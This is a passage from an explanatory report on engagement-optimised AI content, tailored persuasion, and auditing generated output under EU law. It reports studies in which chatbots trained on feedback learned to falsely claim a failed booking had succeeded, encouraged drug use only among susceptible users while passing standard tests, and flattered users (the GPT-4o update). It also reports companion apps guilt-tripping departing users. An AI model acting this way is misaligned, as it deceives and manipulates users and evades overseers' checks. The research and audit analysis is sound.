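One explanation is that people respond alike, so *k* in the formula is small. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research, including 59 experiments on political ads, in which political messages swayed different groups in broadly similar ways. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford looked at data on personality-matched ads and found that matching had a far smaller effect than differences between the ads or in how persuasive people generally find ads. An advertiser with such data would gain more by finding the best ad than by working out who should see which ad.

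Matching ads to one characteristic produced a 70 percent gain, so people do respond differently to some messages. The available data may be too weak to predict the remaining differences. David Rand, who co-wrote the study with Tappin, told MIT News that a company selling products online learns whether people bought them, whereas a campaign rarely gets reliable information about voters' opinions. A platform that optimizes for attention gets even more feedback than a shop, so it could probably learn more than the political results suggest.

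Models may also use good data badly. Hackenburg and Margetts point to an evaluation of nine language models, none of which accurately reproduced the political opinions of 22 American demographic groups. They suggest that training on human feedback can make this worse by leading models to reduce a varied group to its most common view. A message for a young Democrat would then appeal to a stereotype of young Democrats, which could put off the reader. This would help explain why tailoring made the messages on China and NATO less effective.

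Matz and colleagues saw a similar problem when they gave ChatGPT several personality traits at once. It wrote a separate sentence for each trait instead of combining them into one appeal, so they used only one trait per ad. These models were from 2023, and current ones may do better. However, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues included GPT-4.5 in their spring 2025 tests, and the gain from personal data was still below one point.

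### What a longer history could add

The richest profile in these persuasion experiments contained a person's opinion, the reasons for it and nine other facts. A large platform may have years of clicks, searches and viewing times for the same person. The strongest argument for tailoring is that a model could find patterns in such a record that no questionnaire would reveal.

Reading history helps predict which news stories people will click on. Jung and An tested their click-trained model on 20,000 lists of stories that a news service had shown readers. Guessing would identify the clicked story 21.8 percent of the time. The model was right 28.9 percent of the time without the reader's history and 38.2 percent with it, so the history more than doubled its improvement over guessing. The history helped Claude Sonnet 5.5 by about the same amount, although that model had not been trained on clicks.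 For watch time on Kuaishou, however, the viewer's history raised the trained model's accuracy only from 56.2 to 56.8 percent.

The news result is about which story a person will choose, and recommenders already use reading history to predict that. Someone who has read ten articles about cycling will probably click on an eleventh, whoever wrote the headline. This doesn't show that cyclists need different headlines for the same article. Jung and An's headline data can't show whether they do, because Upworthy recorded how many readers clicked on each headline but not who they were.

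In a direct test, a model would use each reader's history to write a headline for the same article. Some readers would see the headline written for them, some would see one written for another reader, and some would see the headline that had done best with everybody. If the usual click rate were 1 percent and tailoring raised it to 1.05 percent, reliably detecting the gain would take more than 600,000 showings in each group. A large platform could easily provide that many showings, but a survey experiment would fall far short.

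An average gain can also hide a large effect on a few people. The 0.43 points that personal data added in political conversations could be a tiny change in everybody or a change of about 21 points in one person in fifty. Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailoring had more effect on people aged 46 or older, but its effect didn't differ significantly by gender, education, party or religion. Their data didn't cover loneliness, gambling problems or compulsive shopping. A tailored exploit would be most likely to work through weaknesses like these, and a platform could infer them from what people watch and buy.

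## Does optimising for engagement produce exploits or better content?

Useful content and exploits can both attract clicks, as the headlines about the dripping tap and the dangerous fruit showed. A 5 percent rise in clicks could therefore mean that content has become clearer and more relevant, more manipulative, or both.

### Measures other than clicks

Other measures can help to tell the two apart, but each can mislead:

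| Measure | Sign of better content | Sign of an exploit | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people say later | They are glad they clicked | They regret it | People may not notice that a trick influenced them |
| Return visits | People come back more | People come back less | People also return out of habit |
| Accuracy | Claims match the facts | Claims are false or exaggerated | A true claim can still exploit a fear |
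| Explaining the technique | The effect remains | The effect disappears | Some tricks work even on people who know about them |

For example, pop-up warnings didn't weaken personality-matched political ads. Either the ads weren't exploiting anyone, or the trick survives a warning.

Counting the manipulative techniques in a text isn't enough to tell how much it influences people. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, most of whom talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers instructed one version of the model to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to guilt and fear. They gave another version a hidden goal but instructed it not to deceive. In conversations about public policy, 30.3 percent of the first version's replies contained at least one manipulative technique, compared with 8.8 percent of the second's. Yet the two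 versions didn't differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

### Training on a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to be popular makes it less honest. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. They were told to stay faithful to the source.

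For each item, the model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, commented on both and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the version that most of them had picked. In a second method, the model also learned to predict their comments. GPT-4o checked the results for harmful content on 1,024 new items per task. These are the shares of texts it flagged before and after training with the second method:

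| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% to 1.27% (up 39.6%) | 2.28% to 2.60% (up 14.0%) |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.69% to 29.87% (up 11.9%) | 23.02% to 24.97% (up 8.5%) |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% to 7.23% (up 26.8%) | 5.08% to 6.41% (up 26.2%) |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% to 4.79% (up 188.6%) | 7.78% to 5.53% (down 28.9%) |
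| Encouraging unsafe acts in social media posts | 1.60% to 1.86% (up 16.3%) | 0.98% to 1.37% (up 39.8%) |

Qwen's disinformation rose by 188.6 percent, but from a low base, going from 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's disinformation fell, although its posts also became more popular.

The disinformation check flagged a text only if it contained a figure that was missing from its source. In one example, the news story reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the post gave 80. This check misses false claims that contain no numbers, and it flags true figures that the model added from outside the source.

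Made-up figures can't explain most of Qwen's gain in popularity. Its trained version won 57.5 percent of comparisons with the untrained one, 7.5 percentage points more than an even split. Made-up figures appeared in about 3 more posts per 100 than before. Even if each of those posts went from winning half its comparisons to winning all of them, that would add only 1.6 points. The rest of the gain could come from livelier writing, from exaggeration that the check missed, or from a style that GPT-4o mini tends to choose, a possibility El and Zou raise.

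In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by two-fifths while its pitches won only 50.5 percent of comparisons, so the extra misrepresentation brought almost no benefit. The paper's abstract makes success and harm look more closely linked than they were, because it pairs Llama's 4.9 percent gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 percent rise in disinformation.

El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. Thirty-eight participants chose between pitches from the trained and untrained models for 49 products, and picked the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent. The simulated audience had picked it 55.9 percent of the time, so the gain carried over to real readers. But participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, without buying anything, so the experiment can't show whether buyers would have been satisfied or felt misled. The statistical test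 also overstates the certainty, because it treated the 925 choices as independent even though each person made about 24 of them.

The harmful changes depended on the audience. The simulated audience in the main experiment included film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced them with short demographic profiles, the models gained at least as much popularity on average. Misrepresentation and populist language still increased, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 77 percent, compared with 189 percent in the main experiment. Real readers might also punish false claims, because they can draw on outside knowledge.

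The experiment shows that training a model for popularity can make it less accurate even when it is instructed to be accurate, as persuasion training did in the British political conversations. It doesn't show that the inaccuracy caused the popularity.

### Manipulating only susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking system failed. Users who heard about the error tended to give a thumbs down, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

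In another setting, users asked for support with problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Only 2 percent of them would approve of a chatbot that encouraged the harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This got the highest score, because encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98 percent, and encouraging no one would have lost that of the 2 percent.

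Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved scores on those tests but barely reduced the harm, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking chatbot from lying about its success, but it learned to talk users out of the trip.

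No real users took part. A language model wrote the users' backgrounds, with hints that the susceptible ones were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and another model simulated their approval. Williams and colleagues report that the result held without explicit hints of gullibility. The study shows that a chatbot can learn to identify susceptible users through training if they reward manipulation and something in the conversation sets them apart, but it can't show how many real people fit that description.

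### Chatbots trained on real users

Companies have trained chatbots on engagement since at least 2023. Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on its users' conversations and used them to choose the best of four replies at each turn, a method called best-of-*n* selection. This made conversations up to 70 percent longer. Choosing among eight replies instead of four added another 6.9 percent.

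A 30-day test compared three reward models with having none:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | 23.6% longer | 12.1% more |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | 3.6% longer | 24.7% more |
| Both | 16.8% longer | 30.3% more |

Avoiding replies that users rejected by asking for another hardly lengthened conversations, but it raised retention twice as much as training for length did. Asking for another reply is a sign of dissatisfaction, so this is fairly good evidence that engagement and quality can rise together. It also shows that a company can choose a measure of engagement that favours quality. However, Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether the app was good for the people who kept coming back.

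A chatbot can also lengthen a conversation by making it hard to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six popular companion apps, including Chai. GPT-4o chatted with each app and then said goodbye, 1,200 times in all. In 37 percent of cases, the app replied with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty or hinted at a secret.

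In experiments with 3,300 American adults, app messages that tried to keep users from leaving increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the increase. The same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. These messages come close to the definition of an attention exploit, because they kept people who had just said they wanted to leave. The 14-fold increase was from a low base, since most people do little after saying goodbye. The audit of the apps' replies also doesn't show whether they came from training on engagement, a developer's instructions or the fiction that models learn from.

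In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta tested the effect of training directly by training a chatbot to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about one reply in a thousand. The reward also included scores for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). In live traffic, giving predicted hearts a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28 percent.

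Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety than a version without the heart reward, and helpfulness fell more with the higher weight. In a fairly harmless case of over-optimisation, the chatbot also learned to add needless farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation.

Still, new users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A share 10 percentage points higher went with 8 percent higher odds of staying. This is only a correlation, and people who already liked the chatbot would probably both give more hearts and stay. Han and colleagues found that hearts generally went with helpfulness but conflicted with safety, partly because users rarely reward a refusal.

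OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company initially judged that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI didn't measure how much each change contributed.

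Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but A/B tests showed that users liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on "short-term feedback".

### Making headlines interesting without clickbait

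Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* that clickbait exaggerates ordinary journalistic techniques. For example, a headline can leave out a detail to arouse interest, and clickbait takes this further by withholding the essential fact to force a click. They cite research by Le Quéré and Matias that found headlines can be too vague or too explicit to attract readers, so withholding more information doesn't always bring more clicks.

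Their system steers a language model as it writes. One additional model estimates how strongly the headline so far uses a chosen technique, and another estimates how much it resembles clickbait. The system ranks each possible next word by

log-probability + *λ*₁ × technique score − *λ*₂ × clickbait score

Suppose the language model assigns equal probability to "shocking" and "new". "Shocking" has a technique score of 0.8 and a clickbait score of 0.9, while "new" has scores of 0.5 and 0.2. If *λ*₁ is 0.5 and *λ*₂ is zero, "shocking" becomes 1.2 times as likely as "new". If *λ*₂ is instead 1, "new" becomes 1.7 times as likely as "shocking".

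The published examples are mixed. One original headline reported that the defence company Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million Pentagon contract. With the clickbait penalty, the system wrote "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?", which leaves out the sum that would have answered the question. The version without the penalty kept the sum.

The clickbait model was trained on Reuters headlines that GPT-4o mini had deliberately exaggerated, so it may be better at recognising GPT-4o mini's style than misleading headlines. Aperstein and colleagues leave tests with readers and clicks to future work, so their system shows how a publisher could penalise clickbait but not how many clicks the publisher would gain or lose.

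### Do the gains last?

People may tire of a technique that works at first. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and relationship-seeking and others cold and formal. Participants rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

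In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. A company that tested the two for one day would have overestimated the later advantage almost threefold. About half of the change came from people tiring of the warm chatbots, whose ratings fell by roughly 3 points over the month, and the rest came from people getting used to the cold ones. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging people found it.

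Attachment didn't fade as enjoyment fell. Users of the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended than users of the cold versions, by 6 points on average, and this gap grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, but their emotional and social health was no better. Across all versions, 23 percent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the warm versions produced one additional case for every 23 users. Falling enjoyment may therefore not protect people from an exploit. However, the researchers scheduled the conversations, so the study doesn't show how long people would have kept talking by choice.

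The click-trained Instagram images' lead shrank, but that doesn't answer the question for ads, because the images' competition had changed too. Ads labelled as AI-made had a lower click rate, which suggests that some people resist such content, but a single measurement can't show whether that resistance is growing.

A generator can avoid showing anyone the same item twice, but this helps only if people tire of individual items rather than their shared style. The chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' study wrote new replies in every session, and the warm ones still became less engaging. New variants may therefore delay fatigue without preventing it.

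Suppose each repeat of a headline cuts its click rate by a fifth, while each new headline built on the same formula has a click rate 2 percent lower than the last. By its tenth showing, the repeated headline would have 13 percent of its original click rate, while the tenth new headline would have 83 percent of the first one's. But the hundredth new headline would be down to 14 percent, and the publisher would need a new formula.

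## How can content be audited when no two viewers see the same thing?

When a generator makes something new for each viewer, an auditor who finds a copy learns only what one person saw, whereas a copy of a recommended video shows what everyone who was sent it saw. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) warned that methods of reproducing, logging and automatically auditing ads would have to adapt, because a model's output depends on the user's query and partly on chance. The problem is still limited for video, since Kuaishou stores its generated ads and shows them to many similar viewers. But chatbots already write a new answer for every user, and some now carry ads.

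### How auditors study shared content

Public ad libraries are the easiest records to use. Meta's library covers ads about politics and social issues, which Meta finds through advertisers' own declarations, automated checks and manual reviews, according to *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025). The library has information on how Meta delivered each ad, and a separate dataset describes the advertiser's intended audience. Neither would explain why a generator produced certain words for a certain person. If a campaign showed each of ten million people a different version, a complete library would need ten million entries, while a library that kept only the advertiser's original would contain none of the versions people saw.

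Researchers also use test accounts, or sock puppets, to see what a platform shows to different kinds of people. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) used custom software to scroll through TikTok and record the ads. The study varied the accounts' names and birth dates and used the price of the phone as a proxy for income.

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) used six TikTok accounts to measure what it calls the profiling effect, which is the share of an account's ads that match its interest minus the share on the same topic among ads seen by accounts of the same age with other interests. If 60 percent of a gaming fan's ads are about games, compared with 20 percent for the others, the effect is 40 percentage points. The adult fitness account received 301 formal ads and the minor's fitness account received none. Minors saw fewer ads overall, but the ads they saw lacked proper disclosure and closely matched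 their interests. An ad library would miss these undisclosed ads because it lists the ads that the platform sells.

With generated content, a test account may receive something that no real person ever sees. That content still shows how the system treats that kind of profile, but the profile has only the traits that researchers thought to give it. An account a few weeks old can't imitate years of late-night viewing by someone with a gambling problem.

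Data donation avoids this weakness. Volunteers install a browser extension or share their records, so researchers see what real people saw. If 1 percent of viewers saw a particular video, a random sample of 300 donors would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But if every viewer's content is unique, donors' records contain nothing that anyone else saw. People who are ashamed of what they watch are also unlikely to volunteer. Removing a donor's name doesn't make the record anonymous, since the ads a person receives can reveal their age, income or politics.

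Finally, researchers can ask a platform for its internal data. This gives the widest view, but a platform that discards generated text after displaying it cannot share that text.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor checks 3,000 random outputs and finds no violation of whatever rule applies. If a share *p* of all outputs were violations, the chance of such a clean sample would be

(1 − *p*)^3,000

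This equals 5 percent when *p* is about 0.001, so the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 output in 1,000 is a violation. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs checked.

A violation rate of 1 in 1,000 amounts to a million violations in a billion impressions. To lower the upper limit on the rate to 1,000 per billion, an auditor would have to check 3 million outputs and find no violations. An auditor of YouTube can start with the most popular videos, which account for most of the viewing time, but that isn't possible when every output has only one viewer.

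Random sampling works even less well if the violations are concentrated among a few people, as they were with the chatbot that learned to manipulate only susceptible users. Suppose 1 percent of viewers are susceptible, one in every 100 outputs they receive is a violation, and nobody else receives any violations. About 30 of the 3,000 random outputs will have gone to susceptible viewers, so the auditor should expect 0.3 violations and has a 74 percent chance of finding none.

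The auditor does much better by sampling from the vulnerable group:

| Who the outputs come from | Outputs needed for a 95% chance of finding a violation |
|---|---|
| Random viewers | 30,000 |
| A group in which one viewer in five is susceptible | 1,500 |
| Susceptible viewers only | 300 |

Guessing which viewers are susceptible makes the audit 20 times smaller, even if only one guess in five is right. It also leaves reviewers with fewer false alarms. Suppose software catches 90 percent of violations but also flags 1 percent of harmless outputs. Fewer than one in 100 flagged outputs is a real violation when the audit uses random viewers, compared with nearly half when it uses susceptible ones.

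An auditor who doesn't know which group is at risk can sample 300 outputs from each of several groups. Twenty groups would require 6,000 outputs. But ten traits with three values each produce 59,049 possible groups, which would require 17.7 million outputs, so someone still has to decide which groups matter.

The number of viewers sampled matters as well as the number of outputs. If 1 percent of viewers were susceptible, a random sample of six accounts would have a 94 percent chance of including none of them, however many outputs each account collected. With 91 accounts, the chance would still be 40 percent.

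### Audits of ads in chatbots

The first detailed study of ads in ChatGPT used 91 test accounts. OpenAI began testing these ads in February 2026 with adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. OpenAI (2026) promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers.

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* that August. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, each account in the study imitated a user from a neighbourhood with a certain income and racial make-up. The accounts held more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

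Accounts from lower-income neighbourhoods were more likely to receive ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98. If that holds across the whole income range, an account from a neighbourhood with a median income $50,000 higher had about 64 percent lower odds. The researchers couldn't tell whether advertisers' targeting, OpenAI's system or the accounts' conversations caused this. They found no significant link between race and seeing ads, but had too few accounts to rule one out.

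In SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, the ads appeared separately from ChatGPT's answers, and in 96 percent of cases the advertiser was not among the sources the answer cited. That fits OpenAI's promise but is a weak test of it, because an answer can favour a company without citing it. A stronger test would be to ask the same questions many times with ads switched on and off, then compare the recommendations.

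SE Ranking, which sells search marketing software, found ads on 29 percent of healthcare prompts, compared with 3 percent in Google's AI Mode. About one ad in seven was unrelated to the prompt. Such figures can go out of date quickly because OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*).

An ad inside a chatbot's answer would be harder to audit. For *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), researchers built a chatbot that worked products into its replies and personalised them using the user's chat history. Software can already find such passages reliably, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). But the evidence comes from inserted ad text and doesn't cover answers that describe the sponsor's product more warmly or leave out a cheaper rival.

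Researchers can test for that kind of bias by giving a model a sponsor and watching what it recommends. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when their instructions gently favoured it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that this work was harder to reproduce than the written description suggested, partly because each trial is random. If a model recommends the sponsored option 60 percent of the time, a test with 100 queries will usually show a rate between 50 and 70 percent. The result also depends on the user's wording. In the same paper, a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models.

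### Separating chance from tailoring

The largest of these audits concerns ads that AI agents receive from other software. An agent can consult outside services, such as a shop's product search, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and some of these services add paid links to their results. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 open services and found evidence of ads on 579 of them, or 0.57 percent.

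They then asked 171 tools that return ads about two topics each, with and without a sign that the user had a more specific intent, such as buying something. They sent each query five times, 15 minutes apart. To compare two responses, they divided the number of ads that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. Repeating a query gave an average overlap of 0.94. Changing the topic lowered it by 0.42, and changing only the user's intent lowered it by 0.40.

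Without the repeated queries, an auditor who gets two different answers can't tell whether the difference came from the query or from random variation. An audit of generated content could apply the same method to viewers by first measuring how much the output varies for one profile, then changing one trait.

Only 9.3 percent of the 6,499 ads that Pouryousef and colleagues checked had an explicit sponsored label. They looked for five kinds of disclosure, including the advertiser's name and why the ad was selected, and 42 percent of the ads had none. Standard web ad-blocking lists recognised 4.5 percent. The audit covers what reaches the agent, so it can't show how many ads or labels the agent passes on to its user. Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching the disclosure to each item as structured data, which an app could display regardless of what the model writes.

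### Auditing the generator and its reward

An auditor with access to the generator can give it invented viewer profiles and compare what it makes for each, without waiting for its output to reach anyone. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) used this method on a model that scores how well an ad fits a search query. Engineering jobs had a relevance score of 0.867 when the query referred to men and 0.270 when it referred to women.

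The wording of a viewer's profile can matter as much as the person it describes. The same jobs scored 0.373 for "young adults" and 0.893 for people aged 22 to 35, although the two groups largely overlap. Auditors therefore need to test several descriptions of each kind of viewer before they can attribute a difference in scores to a trait.

Querying a generator is fairly cheap. At the earlier estimate of 20 cents per ten-second clip, 6,000 videos would cost $1,200, and watching them would take 17 hours. Invented profiles expose nobody's data, although realistic viewing histories might have to come from real people. The main risk is that the company gives the auditor a tamer generator than the one it uses, or that the system treats an unusual profile differently because it looks like a test. The auditor can reduce that risk by sending some queries through ordinary accounts and checking that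 the results agree.

This method also misses what people do with the output. Jiang and colleagues point out that advertisers can take ideas from AdLlama's suggestions for their own text. The finished ad may therefore differ from anything the model wrote.

Auditors could also examine the reward used in training. The formulas that Meta and Kuaishou published contain no measure of whether people were glad they clicked or watched. An auditor could test what a reward model favours by adding a vague threat to each of thousands of honest headlines and checking how much the scores rise. This test needs little computing power and almost no personal data, but companies will object that their reward models are trade secrets.

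A generator can be harmful even if the reward used to train it looks harmless. A company can train several versions and release whichever keeps people watching longest, so engagement shapes the product without being part of the reward. OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o after A/B tests showed that users liked it. An auditor would therefore have to see the rules for choosing versions as well as the reward.

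### Complete logs and holdout groups

A complete log would record every output, the version of the model that made it and the viewer data it used. Auditors could then search all the outputs by group instead of relying on a small sample. Text is cheap to store, since a billion texts of 2 kilobytes each take up 2 terabytes. A billion video clips of 5 megabytes each are expensive to store because they take up 5 petabytes, 2,500 times as much. A company could instead save the inputs and random settings needed to regenerate each clip, but small differences in software or hardware might change the result. Where viewers share stored videos, as at Kuaishou, the log needs only one copy of each.

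Logs create the worst privacy problem of these methods because they combine what people saw with what the company knew about them. To limit this, researchers could work on the company's servers and take away only totals. The company might also omit outputs from the log, which researchers could detect by checking it against donated data. If 1 percent of outputs were missing, checking 300 randomly donated ones would have a 95 percent chance of revealing a gap.

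None of these methods measures how the content affects people. To measure that, a company can withhold generated or tailored content from a randomly chosen holdout group, then compare that group with other users on how long they watch and how many regret watching. The lost revenue would be small. If generated content adds 1 percent to ad revenue, as it did at Kuaishou, withholding it from 1 percent of users costs about 0.01 percent of ad revenue.

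Averages can hide harm to a minority in this test too. Suppose 20 percent of people normally regret their last session, and tailored content raises this to 30 percent among 1 percent of users, with no effect on anyone else. The overall share rises by only 0.1 percentage points, and the test would need about 2.5 million people in each group to detect that reliably. If the company could identify the susceptible users in advance from their past behaviour, about 300 in each group would be enough. But it would have to compile a list of vulnerable people, which is a privacy risk. A company could also make its content look less harmful by measuring return visits instead of regret, or by giving the holdout group unusually dull content. An outside auditor should therefore choose the measures and the alternative feed before the test begins.

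People who switch off personalisation can't replace a holdout group. EU law already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) add that platforms shouldn't nudge users away from it. But people who choose that feed probably differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups wouldn't isolate the effect of tailoring.

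### What European law covers

The European Union has the most detailed rules on this subject, spread over three laws:

| Rule | Does it cover every generated variant? |
|---|---|
| Ad repositories (Digital Services Act, Article 39) | Only ads, and the text doesn't say how to list individual variants |
| Researcher access (Digital Services Act, Article 40) | It can, if the company has kept them |
| Marking AI content (AI Act, Article 50) | Nearly all, but the mark shows only that AI made or altered the content |
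| Ban on manipulation (AI Act, Article 5) | Yes, if the harm is significant |
| Political advertising (Regulation 2024/900) | Every political ad, but nothing else |

Article 39 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to keep a public, searchable record of each ad until a year after they last show it. The record includes the ad's content, who paid for it, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. Storing only the template for a generated ad probably wouldn't count as recording its content. But Article 39 was written for ads that many people see, and it doesn't require platforms to record which personal details produced which version. It also doesn't cover ordinary posts, videos or chatbot answers.

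Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request internal data to study risks to society, and lets regulators ask a company to explain how its algorithms work. Under Article 72, the European Commission can order access to databases and algorithms. These powers could extend to a generator and its reward, though the DSA doesn't require companies to keep a copy of everything they generate.

Chatbots have only just come under these rules. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) gives the end of December as the deadline for compliance, while Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* gives January 2027. The duties include a public archive of ads, as well as the risk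 assessments and annual audits that Rijo describes in *Explaining VLOSE*.

Enforcement has so far dealt with more basic failures than missing variants. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, partly because X's ad repository was unreliable and not transparent enough. The decision also covered the platform's paid blue checkmarks and its obstruction of researchers (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to fix the violations (MediaPost, 2026, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*). TikTok made binding commitments to improve its own repository, with deadlines of 2 to 12 months (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*).

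On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads. Millions of these ads had appeared billions of times in the EU, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*. Meta has a public ad library, so a library alone evidently doesn't keep harmful ads out. The Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concluded that the DSA had not yet made it clearer whether large platforms' safeguards against harmful advertising work.

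### Marking, political ads and manipulation

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026, and those already on the market had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. That might matter for a system like AdLlama, which rewrites text that advertisers supply.

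Marks should help auditors find generated content. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), a study of American campaigns, reports that this is difficult at scale without such data and that candidates may not know their consultants use AI. But a mark doesn't identify the viewer, the data used for tailoring or the goal of the training, so an honest video and an exploit from the same generator could carry identical marks.

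The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Every political ad must carry a label and a notice identifying the sponsor and the amount paid. Advertisers can target people online only with data those people have provided and explicitly agreed to let them use for political ads. They can't use profiling based on sensitive data such as religion or health. They must also explain how the targeting works, including any use of AI to target or deliver the ad. These duties also apply to generated variants of a political ad. Meta and Google announced before the deadline that they would stop carrying political ads in the EU, so the rules have less advertising to cover on the largest platforms. The rules probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that argues for a party if no one has paid for it to do so.

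The rule closest to attention exploits is Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if they impair people's ability to make an informed decision and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that distort behaviour in a significantly harmful way by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*, the 2026 amendments added a ban on apps that make fake nude images, but none of the other changes it lists concern manipulation.

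An extra hour of scrolling may not count as significant harm, even for someone who regrets it. The second ban doesn't mention loneliness or compulsive shopping. Lawyers could also dispute whether a trick that a generator learned from clicks is "purposefully" manipulative, although the first ban covers systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. To prove the effect, a regulator would need evidence like that from a holdout group, and none of these laws explicitly requires a company to keep one.
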